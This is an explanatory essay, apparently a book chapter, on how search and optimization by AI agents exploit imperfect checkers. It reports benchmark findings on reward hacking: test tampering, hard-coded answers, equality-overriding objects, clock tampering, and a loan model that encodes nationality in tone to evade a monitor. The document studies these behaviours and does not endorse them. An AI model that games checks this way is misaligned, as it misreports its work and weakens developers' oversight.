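AlphaEvolve could exploit its scorers because they only approximated what the researchers wanted. If a checker passes every output that meets the true goal and no others, a search has nothing to exploit, and even the most extreme search is harmless. Formal proof comes closest to such a checker.

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about the permanent of a matrix, along with Lean versions. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than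 any polynomial in the size of the matrix. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), reports that the Lean versions are about 73,000 lines for Anthropic and 440,000 for OpenAI. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that Lean certifies the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

A proof that Lean accepts is still a proof however much search went into finding it, even if a company generated a trillion candidates and kept one. The only technical exception is a bug in Lean's kernel, which independent checkers can guard against.

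### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose a bank wants a proof that an account's balance, deposits minus withdrawals, never falls below zero. If a programmer writes the amounts as natural numbers, the theorem is trivially true, because 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers. A search would find a one-line proof and Lean would correctly accept it, but the bank could still be paying out money its customers don't have. The risk is greater if the search also generates the statement, because it then selects for statements that are easy to prove.

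Small mismatches do occur. *An $n^2\log\log n$ Lower Bound for Permanent Circuits with Valid Division* (2026) builds on a result whose Lean version uses a smaller value for one quantity than the printed manuscript. The announcement of a result can also be broader than its proof. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI's published work on the equations of fluid flow, which includes a Lean version, was narrower than the claim the company announced.

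A proof can also rest on unproved assumptions. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* claims to give a machine-verified proof of P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The proof adds two axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. *p-neq-np-lean* describes both as classical results, but if either is false as written, Lean could derive anything from it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* still listed P versus NP as open on December 3, 2026.

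People can check for these problems without reading the whole proof. *A $(17/7-o(1))n$ Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) comes with a list that matches each result in the paper to a formal theorem, and an audit confirms that the proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms. The paper also defines circuits in two ways and proves that both compute the same function, which makes a mistake in the definition less likely.

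A correct proof may still be of little use. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The next day, Aaronson wrote on the blog *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward the conjecture for years, found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines of Lean long.

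Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, and mathematicians also want to understand it. But an unreadable proof harms nobody, and in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson expects practical value to follow once people understand the ideas.

### When some wrong answers pass

Most checkers sometimes pass a wrong answer. Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability $p$. The test suite passes every correct program, but it also passes a wrong one with probability $f$, the false-positive rate. An attempt is then correct and accepted with probability $p$, and wrong but accepted with probability $f(1-p)$. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is

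$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p + f(1-p)}$$

If $p$ and $f$ are both 1%, this is 0.0099/0.0199, or almost half. The tests catch 99% of wrong programs, but the model writes 99 wrong programs for every correct one, so about one wrong program passes for each correct one.

Resampling until something passes doesn't help. Let $a = p + f(1-p)$ be the chance that an attempt passes. The chance that the first pass comes at attempt $k$ and is wrong is $(1-a)^{k-1} f(1-p)$. Adding this up over $n$ attempts and dividing by the chance that anything passes gives

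$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} (1-a)^{k-1} f(1-p)}{1 - (1-a)^n} = \frac{f(1-p)}{a}$$

The number of attempts cancels out.

| Attempts allowed | Correct program returned | Wrong program returned | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 9.1% | 81.8% |
| 100 | 43.5% | 43.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,000 | 50.3% | 49.7% | about 0% |

More attempts never lower the chance of getting a correct program here, unlike with the learned reward models that overrate unusual answers. But they do replace visible failures with wrong programs that look right.

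By the formula, $f$ must be about a hundredth of $p$ to keep the share of wrong answers near 1%. If correct solutions turn up once in 100 attempts, the checker can pass only one in 10,000 wrong answers. If they turn up once in a million, it can pass only one in 100 million. People use strong search to find rare solutions, so a stronger search needs a better checker.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit on two sets of short programming problems. They took programs that passed the original tests and ran them on much larger test suites. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. It had passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Even with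 unlimited attempts, some of these models couldn't match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

They also set a penalty for wrong programs. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. This limit comes from mixing easy and hard problems. The formula for a single problem can't explain it, because under that formula, whether another attempt is worth making doesn't depend on how many came before.

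Suppose half the problems have $p = 50\%$ and half have $p = 0.1\%$, with $f = 1\%$ for both. On the first attempt, 3% of accepted programs are wrong. After ten attempts, the model has passed nearly all the easy problems, and about 91% of the programs that pass from then on are wrong. If accepting a wrong program still counts four times as much as accepting a correct one, it is best to stop after four attempts.

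The models and tests in that study are old, but the formula doesn't depend on the model. The value of $f$ can still change, because it depends on the checker and on which wrong answers a model writes.

### When the answer can change the check

The calculation treats false positives as accidents, but a model can also produce them deliberately. Researchers gave about 80 open models 250 Python puzzles, each with a short function that checks the answer. In a simple puzzle of this kind, the solver must find a number whose square equals a target.

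Some models returned an object of a type they had defined instead of a number. Python lets programmers decide what the equality test does for a new type, and the models made it always return true, so every equality test in the checker succeeded whatever the puzzle required. The answer to another puzzle had to be a three-character string that appears more than eight times in the digits of $8^{2888}$. A model returned the single character "8", wrapped in a type whose length it had defined as three.

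Most models rarely did this, but exploits made up more than 10% of the apparent solutions from gpt-oss-120b. The researchers discovered these exploits only because the model's high scores led them to look at the programs.

These checkers would be exact if every answer were an ordinary number or string. They fail because the answer supplies its own definition of equality, whereas Lean's kernel applies fixed rules to a finished proof. A developer can fix the puzzles by running the model's code separately, converting the answer to plain text and passing only that text to the checker. The researchers instead wrote a program to scan for these tricks. It correctly classified 70 exploits and 26 legitimate solutions, but they had refined it on labeled examples, so it may do worse on new tricks.

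### Why coding rewards wear out

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team argues that no fixed reward for coding agents stays effective as the agents improve. A good reward has to be practical to use in training, reflect what people want and resist exploitation by a strong agent, but each of the usual checkers lacks one of these properties.

| Checker | Cheap enough for training | Reflects what people want | Holds up against a strong agent |
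|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests (short automatic tests of a program) | Yes | Only a small part | Fairly well |
| Language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

Their data show that some exploits still worked after the team had closed known loopholes in its training environment. Runs in which the agent tampered with the evaluation code passed less often than average (41% versus 60%), but runs that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time. Tests check only the finished program, so they don't detect whether the agent wrote the fix or found it.

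The team then trained with its proposed monitor, which penalizes suspicious actions. Another agent regularly reviewed recent runs for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. The table shows average results over three benchmarks.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without triggering the monitor | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests but triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
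| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the agent that cheated more. But the monitor used in training also labeled the cheating in the results, so some of the 60.5% could come from shortcuts it doesn't detect.

Judging whole software projects is harder still. The team had an agent evaluate up to four versions of each project, and it picked the version with the best test results 58% of the time. Better instructions raised this to 67%, but even more detailed ones lowered it to 60%. The agent sometimes repaired the code before grading it, or excused failed tests. Since it often chose wrongly among four candidates, it would be a poor basis for a search through thousands.

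The claim that no fixed reward lasts is too broad if it includes formal proofs. The Qwen team cites Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. But a developer can require the agent to supply a proof with its program, and checking that proof is routine. The claim about fixed rewards is much stronger for ordinary software, where nobody has written down everything the program should do.

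### Hardening an imperfect checker

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, the US standards institute, published advice in late 2025 on cheating in agent evaluations. It recommends:

- keeping agents from editing the files used for scoring, and adding tests they can't see;
- running coding evaluations offline;
- stating the rules in the prompt and failing runs that break them;
- using several AI reviewers to read transcripts, since spot checks miss rare behavior, and telling them the intended solution.

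In its own evaluations, NIST found leaked solutions and agents that gamed the grader. It counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent. One benchmark requires agents to attack a server through a particular software flaw, and NIST added a rule that they fail if they cause the required damage any other way.

Some newer benchmarks build in similar defenses. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) runs its checker in a separate container on a copy of the agent's work, and usually retests features from earlier steps. When the task is to make code faster, the agent gets credit only if the results are correct and the speedup beats a reference solution's. Larger speedups earn no extra credit, so a fake thousandfold speedup scores no higher than an honest one that beats the reference.

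Such defenses can work, but agents often try to get around them. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take agents hours, reports that agents attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 tasks the researchers audited, but none of the exploits earned a reward. Exploit attempts used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, so an agent could try between 2 and 20 exploits with the tokens needed for one honest attempt. The paper also cites a study that found exploitable checkers in over 15% of tasks across five other benchmarks.

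### Which tasks can support strong search

The best candidates are tasks where people can state the goal completely and a program can check it exactly.

| Task | What a pass establishes | Good enough for strong search? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a formal statement that people have read | The statement is true | Yes |
| Factoring a number, or arranging points on a grid | The answer is right | Yes, with exact arithmetic |
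| Writing a program with a proof that it meets a specification | The program meets the specification | Yes, if the specification covers what matters |
| Fixing a bug, checked by tests | The program passes those tests | Only with isolation, hidden tests and monitoring, and less so for rare solutions |
| Designing a web page, answering a customer or writing a research report | A judge gave it a high score | No |

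Research answers are also hard to check because facts change. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a checker using stored web pages can approve an answer that was correct when the pages were saved but is now outdated. It says the main obstacle in training research agents is often verification rather than raw capability.

Even a perfect checker checks only the finished output. An agent looking for a proof could break into other people's computers to get more processing power, and Lean would still accept the proof. This hardly matters when a search runs inside a closed program that can only write candidates. An agent with network access and hours to work also needs limits on what it does while it searches.

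## Do long-running agents maximize, or stop at good enough?

A maximizer looks for the option with the highest score, and a satisficer stops at the first option that meets a threshold. Both keep working until they meet the threshold, so their behavior differs only after that.

Suppose the online shop tells an agent to sell 50 old pairs of shoes by the end of the month, and the agent sells the last pair on the 20th.

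| Test | Maximizer | Satisficer | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it keep going after it meets the target? | Keeps discounting shoes | Stops | The prompt may ask for as many sales as possible |
| Does its effort rise with its budget? | Uses all the time and money it gets | Uses what the target requires | A hard target uses up the budget either way |
| Does it give up other values for more score? | Misleads a customer to sell pair 51 | Has no reason to after pair 50 | The agent may not know that the shop cares about honesty |
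| Does it pursue one aim across many steps? | Yes, and it changes methods that stop working | Yes, until it meets the target | Habit can produce the same steps |

A satisficer isn't automatically safe. An agent that takes the first thing that works may lie if lying is the easiest way to sell the fiftieth pair. Exploits can also take much less work than honest solutions, as in SWE-Marathon, so an agent that stops at the first program to pass the tests could easily stop at an exploit.

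Habit is harder to rule out. An agent that cuts the price by a dollar every morning seems to be pursuing sales, even if it does so only because its log records a cut on every earlier morning. The shop could test this by telling the agent that each sale now loses money and seeing whether the cuts stop. Reinforcement learning makes habit even harder to distinguish from pursuit of a goal, because training on the results of whole tasks reinforces whichever steps led to high scores. A model that never compares two plans can therefore still produce a sequence of steps that looks carefully optimized.

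### Goals in plain words

When GPT-4 was state of the art, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that agents built on language models are much easier to align than earlier agents. These agents store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences, and a language model uses them to choose the agent's next action.

Their examples come from older reinforcement learning. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one but rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the red brick over. Another agent played a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. A language agent doesn't need a reward formula like these. Someone tells it to put the red brick on the blue one, and it interprets this as an instruction to stack the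 brick, not to flip it over.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Joe Carlsmith's estimate, which implies about a 10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI if general AI arrives. They think language agents should lower this chance by roughly a factor of ten. To illustrate, they reduce the probabilities of Carlsmith's individual steps in two different ways, which lowers the total to 1.9% or 0.05%.

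Current models understand instructions of this kind, and wording changes what agents do, as in Phan and colleagues' chess test. But a model can understand a goal and still fail to act on it, as when Claude Opus 5 opened a file it had decided to leave alone.

The argument also assumed that language agents and reinforcement learning agents were separate kinds, but developers have since combined them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had recommended investing in language agents instead of reinforcement learning agents. Alibaba's coding agents were correctly instructed, in plain language, to fix a bug. But training rewarded them for passing tests, and this mistake in the reward led them to learn to download the answer.

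They also thought hidden goals were unlikely, partly because the language model inside an agent would have no indication that its outputs were driving the agent's actions. But developers now train models specifically to act as agents and describe the available tools to them. Plans in plain language are still useful for monitoring, but only to the extent that they match what the model then does.

### Choosing a plan without maximizing its rating

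Alex Turner and Garrett Baker made a different argument in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), about what an agent is trying to do when it evaluates its own plans.

In one thought experiment, a mother wants her child to work hard. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing whatever she would rate as hard work. At first the two behave alike. As the second child gets smarter, he notices flaws in her ratings and starts to exploit them, because a high rating is all he wants. With enough intelligence, he might find a strange sequence of scribbles that she would rate extremely highly, which the first child has no reason to look for.

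The second child is what Turner calls a grader-optimizer. In a follow-up, *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner stresses that an agent can plan without being one. Someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that feels best is using an evaluation, but isn't searching for the plan that would produce the best possible feeling. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against agents as intelligent as the ones it will face, and so wants designs that don't need one.

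The best-rated plan tends to be more overrated when there are more plans to choose from, for the same reason that the top score in best-of-$n$ rises with $n$. If the plans are equally good and the rating errors are normally distributed, the best-rated of three is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average, far less than the best-rated of a million.

Wei Dai, one of the commenters, replied that an AI that doesn't maximize would lose to one that does in fair economic competition. Turner answered that maximizing over all plans is wasteful, since the agent must spend effort defending its own evaluator against the bad plans it has gone looking for. A sensible agent, he said, would avoid thinking about most of them. Dai objected that an agent still maximizes among the plans it does consider, and that people fall for scams and invent cults with ordinary amounts of thinking. Dai added that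 an AI as capable as a whole society might need to search as much as one does.

Other commenters suggested that people draw plans from a model of plausible plans and favor those likely to work. One called this a reinvention of quantilization, with the same adjustable tradeoff between safety and capability. Another argued that it was just maximizing with a penalty for unusual actions, in effect the same mathematics as training with a KL penalty. That argument holds for the whole distribution of plans but not for any single plan. A plan drawn from the best distribution is usually fairly ordinary, while a search for the single top-scoring essay in praise of a company might return the word "good" 600 times.

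Current language models seem to search narrowly on their own. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) used three of them to optimize mathematical functions and physical designs. The models searched greedily and explored less of the space than any other method tested. On the physical tasks, where good solutions were isolated, all three did worse than a standard numerical optimizer. This fits Turner's picture of an agent that considers a few plans, although here the narrow search was a weakness.

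The difference between the two children can be measured. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, whether the late o3 snapshot kept its promise depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded, so it looks much more like the child who wants good ratings. The snapshot had no safety training, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning can push a model in the direction Turner warned about.

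Dai's point about competition also applies outside the agent. Even if an agent considers only three plans, a developer can run 1,000 copies and keep the highest-scoring result, which makes the overall search much stronger than the agent's own.

### Do long runs fail in a consistent direction?

If agents were effective maximizers of a wrong goal, their failures should point the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by running the same model on the same task at least 30 times. They split its errors into two parts:

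$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average behavior is from the right answer, and variance is how much the runs differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, bug-fixing tasks checked by unit tests, and questions about AI risk. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every run.

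Longer runs usually come from harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. When they split each question's runs at the median length, the longer runs were markedly more incoherent but about as accurate. But setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for most models. So incoherence rises mainly when a run turns out unusually long for its question.

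More capable models weren't reliably more coherent. Larger Qwen3 models became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors became more incoherent or stayed about the same. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimizer moving step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that their ability to identify the right target improved faster than their ability to move toward it consistently.

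Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is good evidence against picturing these models as relentless optimizers over long runs. But the measure says less about goals than its name suggests, which is easiest to see for a task with one test. If a model passes with probability $p$, its error is $1-p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Error-incoherence is then

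$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

A model that always fails has an incoherence of 0, whether it is pursuing a wrong goal or just can't do the task. An exploit that passes the test doesn't count as an error. An agent's outcomes could also vary while it pursues one wrong aim, for example if it lies to a supplier in one run and overcharges a customer in another.

The researchers believe the rewards in their tasks had no serious faults. Where the reward is faulty, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model follows its training objective more closely. They therefore say their results make research on reward hacking more important.

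Incoherence in single runs also doesn't prevent selection across runs from favoring an exploit. Suppose an agent uses an exploit in 5% of runs and does something different in each of the others. If the same scorer judges every run and gives the exploit the highest score, keeping the best of 100 runs returns the exploit 99.4% of the time. The selected output can therefore be consistent even though the agent's behavior varies from run to run.

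### Running a simulated business

Agents in business simulations are closer to the long-running agents that worry people. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs one vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying fees. A run lasts roughly 2,000 messages, according to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026).

Some runs made good money, but every model had trouble staying on task. An agent would typically misread its situation, such as by believing an order had already arrived, and then get stuck in a loop or abandon the business. Even the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had runs that failed badly. Models generally stagnated well after their memory had filled up, so full memory wasn't the cause.

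An agent that abandons its vending machine hasn't met any target, so it isn't satisficing. The same is true of agents that stop early on research tasks. *BixBench3* (2026), which tests agents on large computational biology studies, found that premature stopping was about twice as common among the lowest-scoring attempts as among attempts overall, and that only one of the 65 best attempts stopped too early.

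Later simulations are harder. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers, and in its Arena version several agents compete, each with its own machine. These settings give an agent more reasons to bargain hard or deceive, but they can't show by themselves whether it is a maximizer by nature. The score is money and has no upper limit, so an agent that keeps raising its profit may only be doing what the task rewards.

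The test would be more informative if the operator asked for a balance of $5,000 by the end of the year, said that more had no value, and left the agent running for half the year after it reached the target. An agent that kept pressing suppliers for better terms after reaching $5,000 would fail the first test in the table. If the agent was honest with customers while working toward $5,000 but lied to them after the operator raised the target, that would show it was willing to give up honesty for a higher score.

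### When balancing turns into runaway consumption

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four simple simulations where more is explicitly not better, with ten runs of 100 steps per model. In one simulation, the model had to keep a level near a target, as a body does with its temperature. In another, it had to do this for two independent levels at once. The third rewarded balanced gathering of two resources, and the fourth involved harvesting a renewable resource without exhausting it.

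Both models mostly managed the single level. With two levels, they often did well for a while and then drove one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini started asking for 15 units of the second resource, then 20, 25 and 30, and kept raising its requests, with a few interruptions, until it was asking for 325. It finished 10,978 units above a target of 100.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare such failures to runaway optimizers. The rewards suggest that the model wasn't maximizing, though the level alone resembles runaway optimization. In step 99, the model earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for exceeding the target. An agent maximizing its total reward would have stopped long before. Even an agent maximizing only consumption would have had no reason to go up by five at a time, because the rules set no limit on how much it could take and it could have requested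 a million units at once.

The steady rise looks more like the model continuing the pattern in its own history, which is one of the explanations the researchers suggest. In the steps they published from this run, the model kept the other level within 10 units of its target and topped it up when it fell, so it hadn't forgotten how to do the task.

The resource-balancing runs are similar. Each step allowed ten units, and the reward for each resource grew more slowly as the amount gathered rose. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, shifted toward the first resource, and from step 11 gave it all ten units every time. It ended with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. By the reward formula, this earned about 254 points for gathering, while an even split would have earned about 337. In the final step, the penalty for imbalance was 460 points. Explicitly telling the models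 to balance the two resources helped but didn't prevent the failures.

This is a very clear example of the habit problem described at the start of the section. If an agent controls real spending, a runaway habit costs as much as a runaway goal, but the remedies differ. A cap on each order or a shorter history might stop a habit, while a determined maximizer would look for a way around the cap. Every prompt included the full history, which the task didn't require, so running the simulations without it would help distinguish a habit from a goal.

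The evidence is limited to two models that were already old and small by 2026. Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish their logs but no overall failure rates, and they chose the runs described in the paper to illustrate failures.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent a reason to plan across steps. An early action gets credit for any reward it makes possible later, so training can reinforce a first step whose only use is to fool the grader in the tenth. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes removing that credit.

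At step $i$, ordinary training favors the action that maximizes

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} r_j\right]$$

MONA replaces the sum of later rewards with an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be:

$$r_i + r^A_i$$

The agent can still learn to take steps that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see why they should.

One MONA experiment uses a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. The researchers want only one box in the hole, but an agent can score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. If the intended route takes 10 moves and the exploit takes 20, they earn 0.9 and 1.8 points. Ordinary training credits the move that blocked the camera with the reward for the second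 box. Under MONA, that move loses 0.01 and earns no extra approval, because it doesn't help get one box into the hole. The MONA agent didn't learn the exploit, but agents trained to look further ahead did.

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor programs passed. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests, across ten training runs for each method.

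In the other experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's income, which was barely above expenses, as a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA-trained model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

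A monitor's penalty for mentioning nationality probably didn't cause the hidden message. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions instead, and the model still used tone. It seems to have been reluctant to mention nationality before training began.

MONA agents still maximize, but only approval for a single step. They can still cheat within that step, for example by writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Turner similarly argues in the follow-up essay that a smart agent seeking an overseer's approval for each action will find an action that fools the overseer, if actions can be as rich as three paragraphs of text. Shorter steps reduce this risk but require more judgements. On a long coding task, the overseer would have to judge each turn or group of turns in advance.

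The judgement also has to come before the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the outcome when a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task. The agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, and the exploit returned.

MONA's largest drawback is that it can make agents less capable. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved that move, so a MONA agent would have had little chance to learn it. This would have been a loss with no benefit in return, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the score is faulty, a step that no human can justify might be brilliant or might be an exploit, and using MONA means giving up both. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could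 still monitor and correct.

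## Why do agents cheat most on tasks they cannot otherwise pass?

An agent that stops once a result is good enough can still produce an extreme result if no ordinary one meets the standard. Suppose the online shop sends the first draft reply whose predicted rating reaches a threshold. If only extreme drafts reach that threshold, the shop will send an extreme draft.

| Threshold | What the shop usually sends | Drafts needed on average |
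|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | An apology and a small voucher (95% of the time) | 2.5 |
| 4.5 | A full refund (99.5%) | 50 |
| 4.8 | The false promise of free shoes (always) | 10,000 |

At 4.8 the shop isn't looking for the highest-scoring reply, but it sends the same reply that an argmax would pick.

The same thing can happen to an agent that only wants to pass a test. Say that on each attempt it passes honestly with probability $a$ and passes through an exploit with probability $b$, and that it stops at its first pass or after $n$ attempts. The chance that it ends with an exploit is

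$$\frac{b}{a+b}\left[1-(1-a-b)^n\right]$$

The fraction is the share of passes that are exploits, and the bracket is the chance of passing at all. In this table, $b$ stays at 1% while only the honest pass rate changes.

| Task | Attempts allowed | Honest pass | Exploit | No pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ($a$ = 30%) | 10 | 94.4% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Easy | 100 | 96.8% | 3.2% | about 0% |
| Hard ($a$ = 0.1%) | 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 89.5% |
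| Hard | 100 | 6.1% | 60.8% | 33.1% |

With 100 attempts, the agent cheats 19 times as often on the hard task as on the easy one, even though it is no more willing to cheat. On the hard task it rarely gets an honest pass that would make it stop, so it has more chances to cheat. A real agent might also become more willing to cheat after repeated failures, which would widen the difference.

The argument doesn't apply to an agent that reports failure after a few honest attempts, because it stops before reaching the exploit, however hard the task is.

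### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) sets the honest pass rate to zero by changing the tests in programming tasks from two existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written description. For example, a test might expect a function to return 3 where the description implies 2. The instructions told agents not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass breaks the instructions. Agents could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed.

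On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test had a wrong expected value and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it cheated 2.9% of the time. The honest pass rate was zero in all three cases, so impossibility alone doesn't determine how often an agent cheats. The agents had more tools and files to work with in the software projects, which may have made exploits easier to find.

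Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) object in *EvilGenie* that some of these cheats corrected a faulty test, which a developer might want even though the instructions forbade it. Their own benchmark contains 154 hard programming problems, most of which can be solved honestly. In nine of them, the tests either accept only one of several valid answers or contain a mistake, and some of those nine are almost impossible to pass honestly.

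| Coding agent | Hard-coded answers, 145 clear problems | Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 3 of 9 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2 of 9 |

Nine problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the difference is large for all three agents. GPT-5 almost never cheated on ImpossibleBench's short problems, even when it had tools. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to hard-code a valid but arbitrary answer than a wrong one.

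### Harder versions of the same tasks

A better test of the argument makes honest work harder but keeps the same shortcuts available. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) did this with 13 models on technical work such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each task has a standard version and a hard one. The hard version has 2 to 10 times as much data, adds decoys and extra hidden checks, and sets tighter limits on time and memory. An honest solution typically takes 12 tool calls on the standard version and 23 on the hard one.

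| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The cheating rate rose on the hard versions for all 13 models. The two increases from zero are too small to be statistically significant individually, so the evidence is the pattern across models. That pattern fits the threshold argument well, so a clean record on easy tasks is weak evidence that a model won't cheat on harder ones. Even on the hard versions, most runs involved no cheating.

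Agents may also cheat more when they can't tell whether their honest work will pass, because that gives them a reason to look for something that surely will. Thaman linked tasks into chains, where each step needs the output of the one before, and exploit rates jumped when chains reached five steps. The fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check for itself.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the threshold determines which program is chosen. A coding agent had to write a C compiler, and a tree search around it favored the versions that passed the most visible tests. An early version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set. The search instead chose a 2,900-line table of stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. A developer who stopped at the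 first program to pass half of the visible tests could have kept the real compiler. With a threshold of 90%, only the table qualifies, so stopping at the threshold gives the same result as searching for the maximum.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has also found cheating on demanding tasks. According to Zhong and colleagues, METR reported in 2025 that models such as o3 cheated in increasingly sophisticated ways, including by tampering with the clock that timed their programs. MIRI's September 2026 review cites a METR report covering February and March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. That figure includes failed efforts to cheat, so it isn't directly comparable with ImpossibleBench's rates, which count only passes.

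### Do more capable models cheat more?

The results conflict, as MIRI's review acknowledges.

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | More capable models generally cheat more, but newer Claude models cheat less than Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| A June 2026 report by Cursor, a coding tool company | More capable models generally cheat more, except GPT models |
| METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested in the same setup |
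| EvilGenie | No clear trend over time, and less cheating by more capable Anthropic reasoning models |
| SpecBench | More capable models have smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests |

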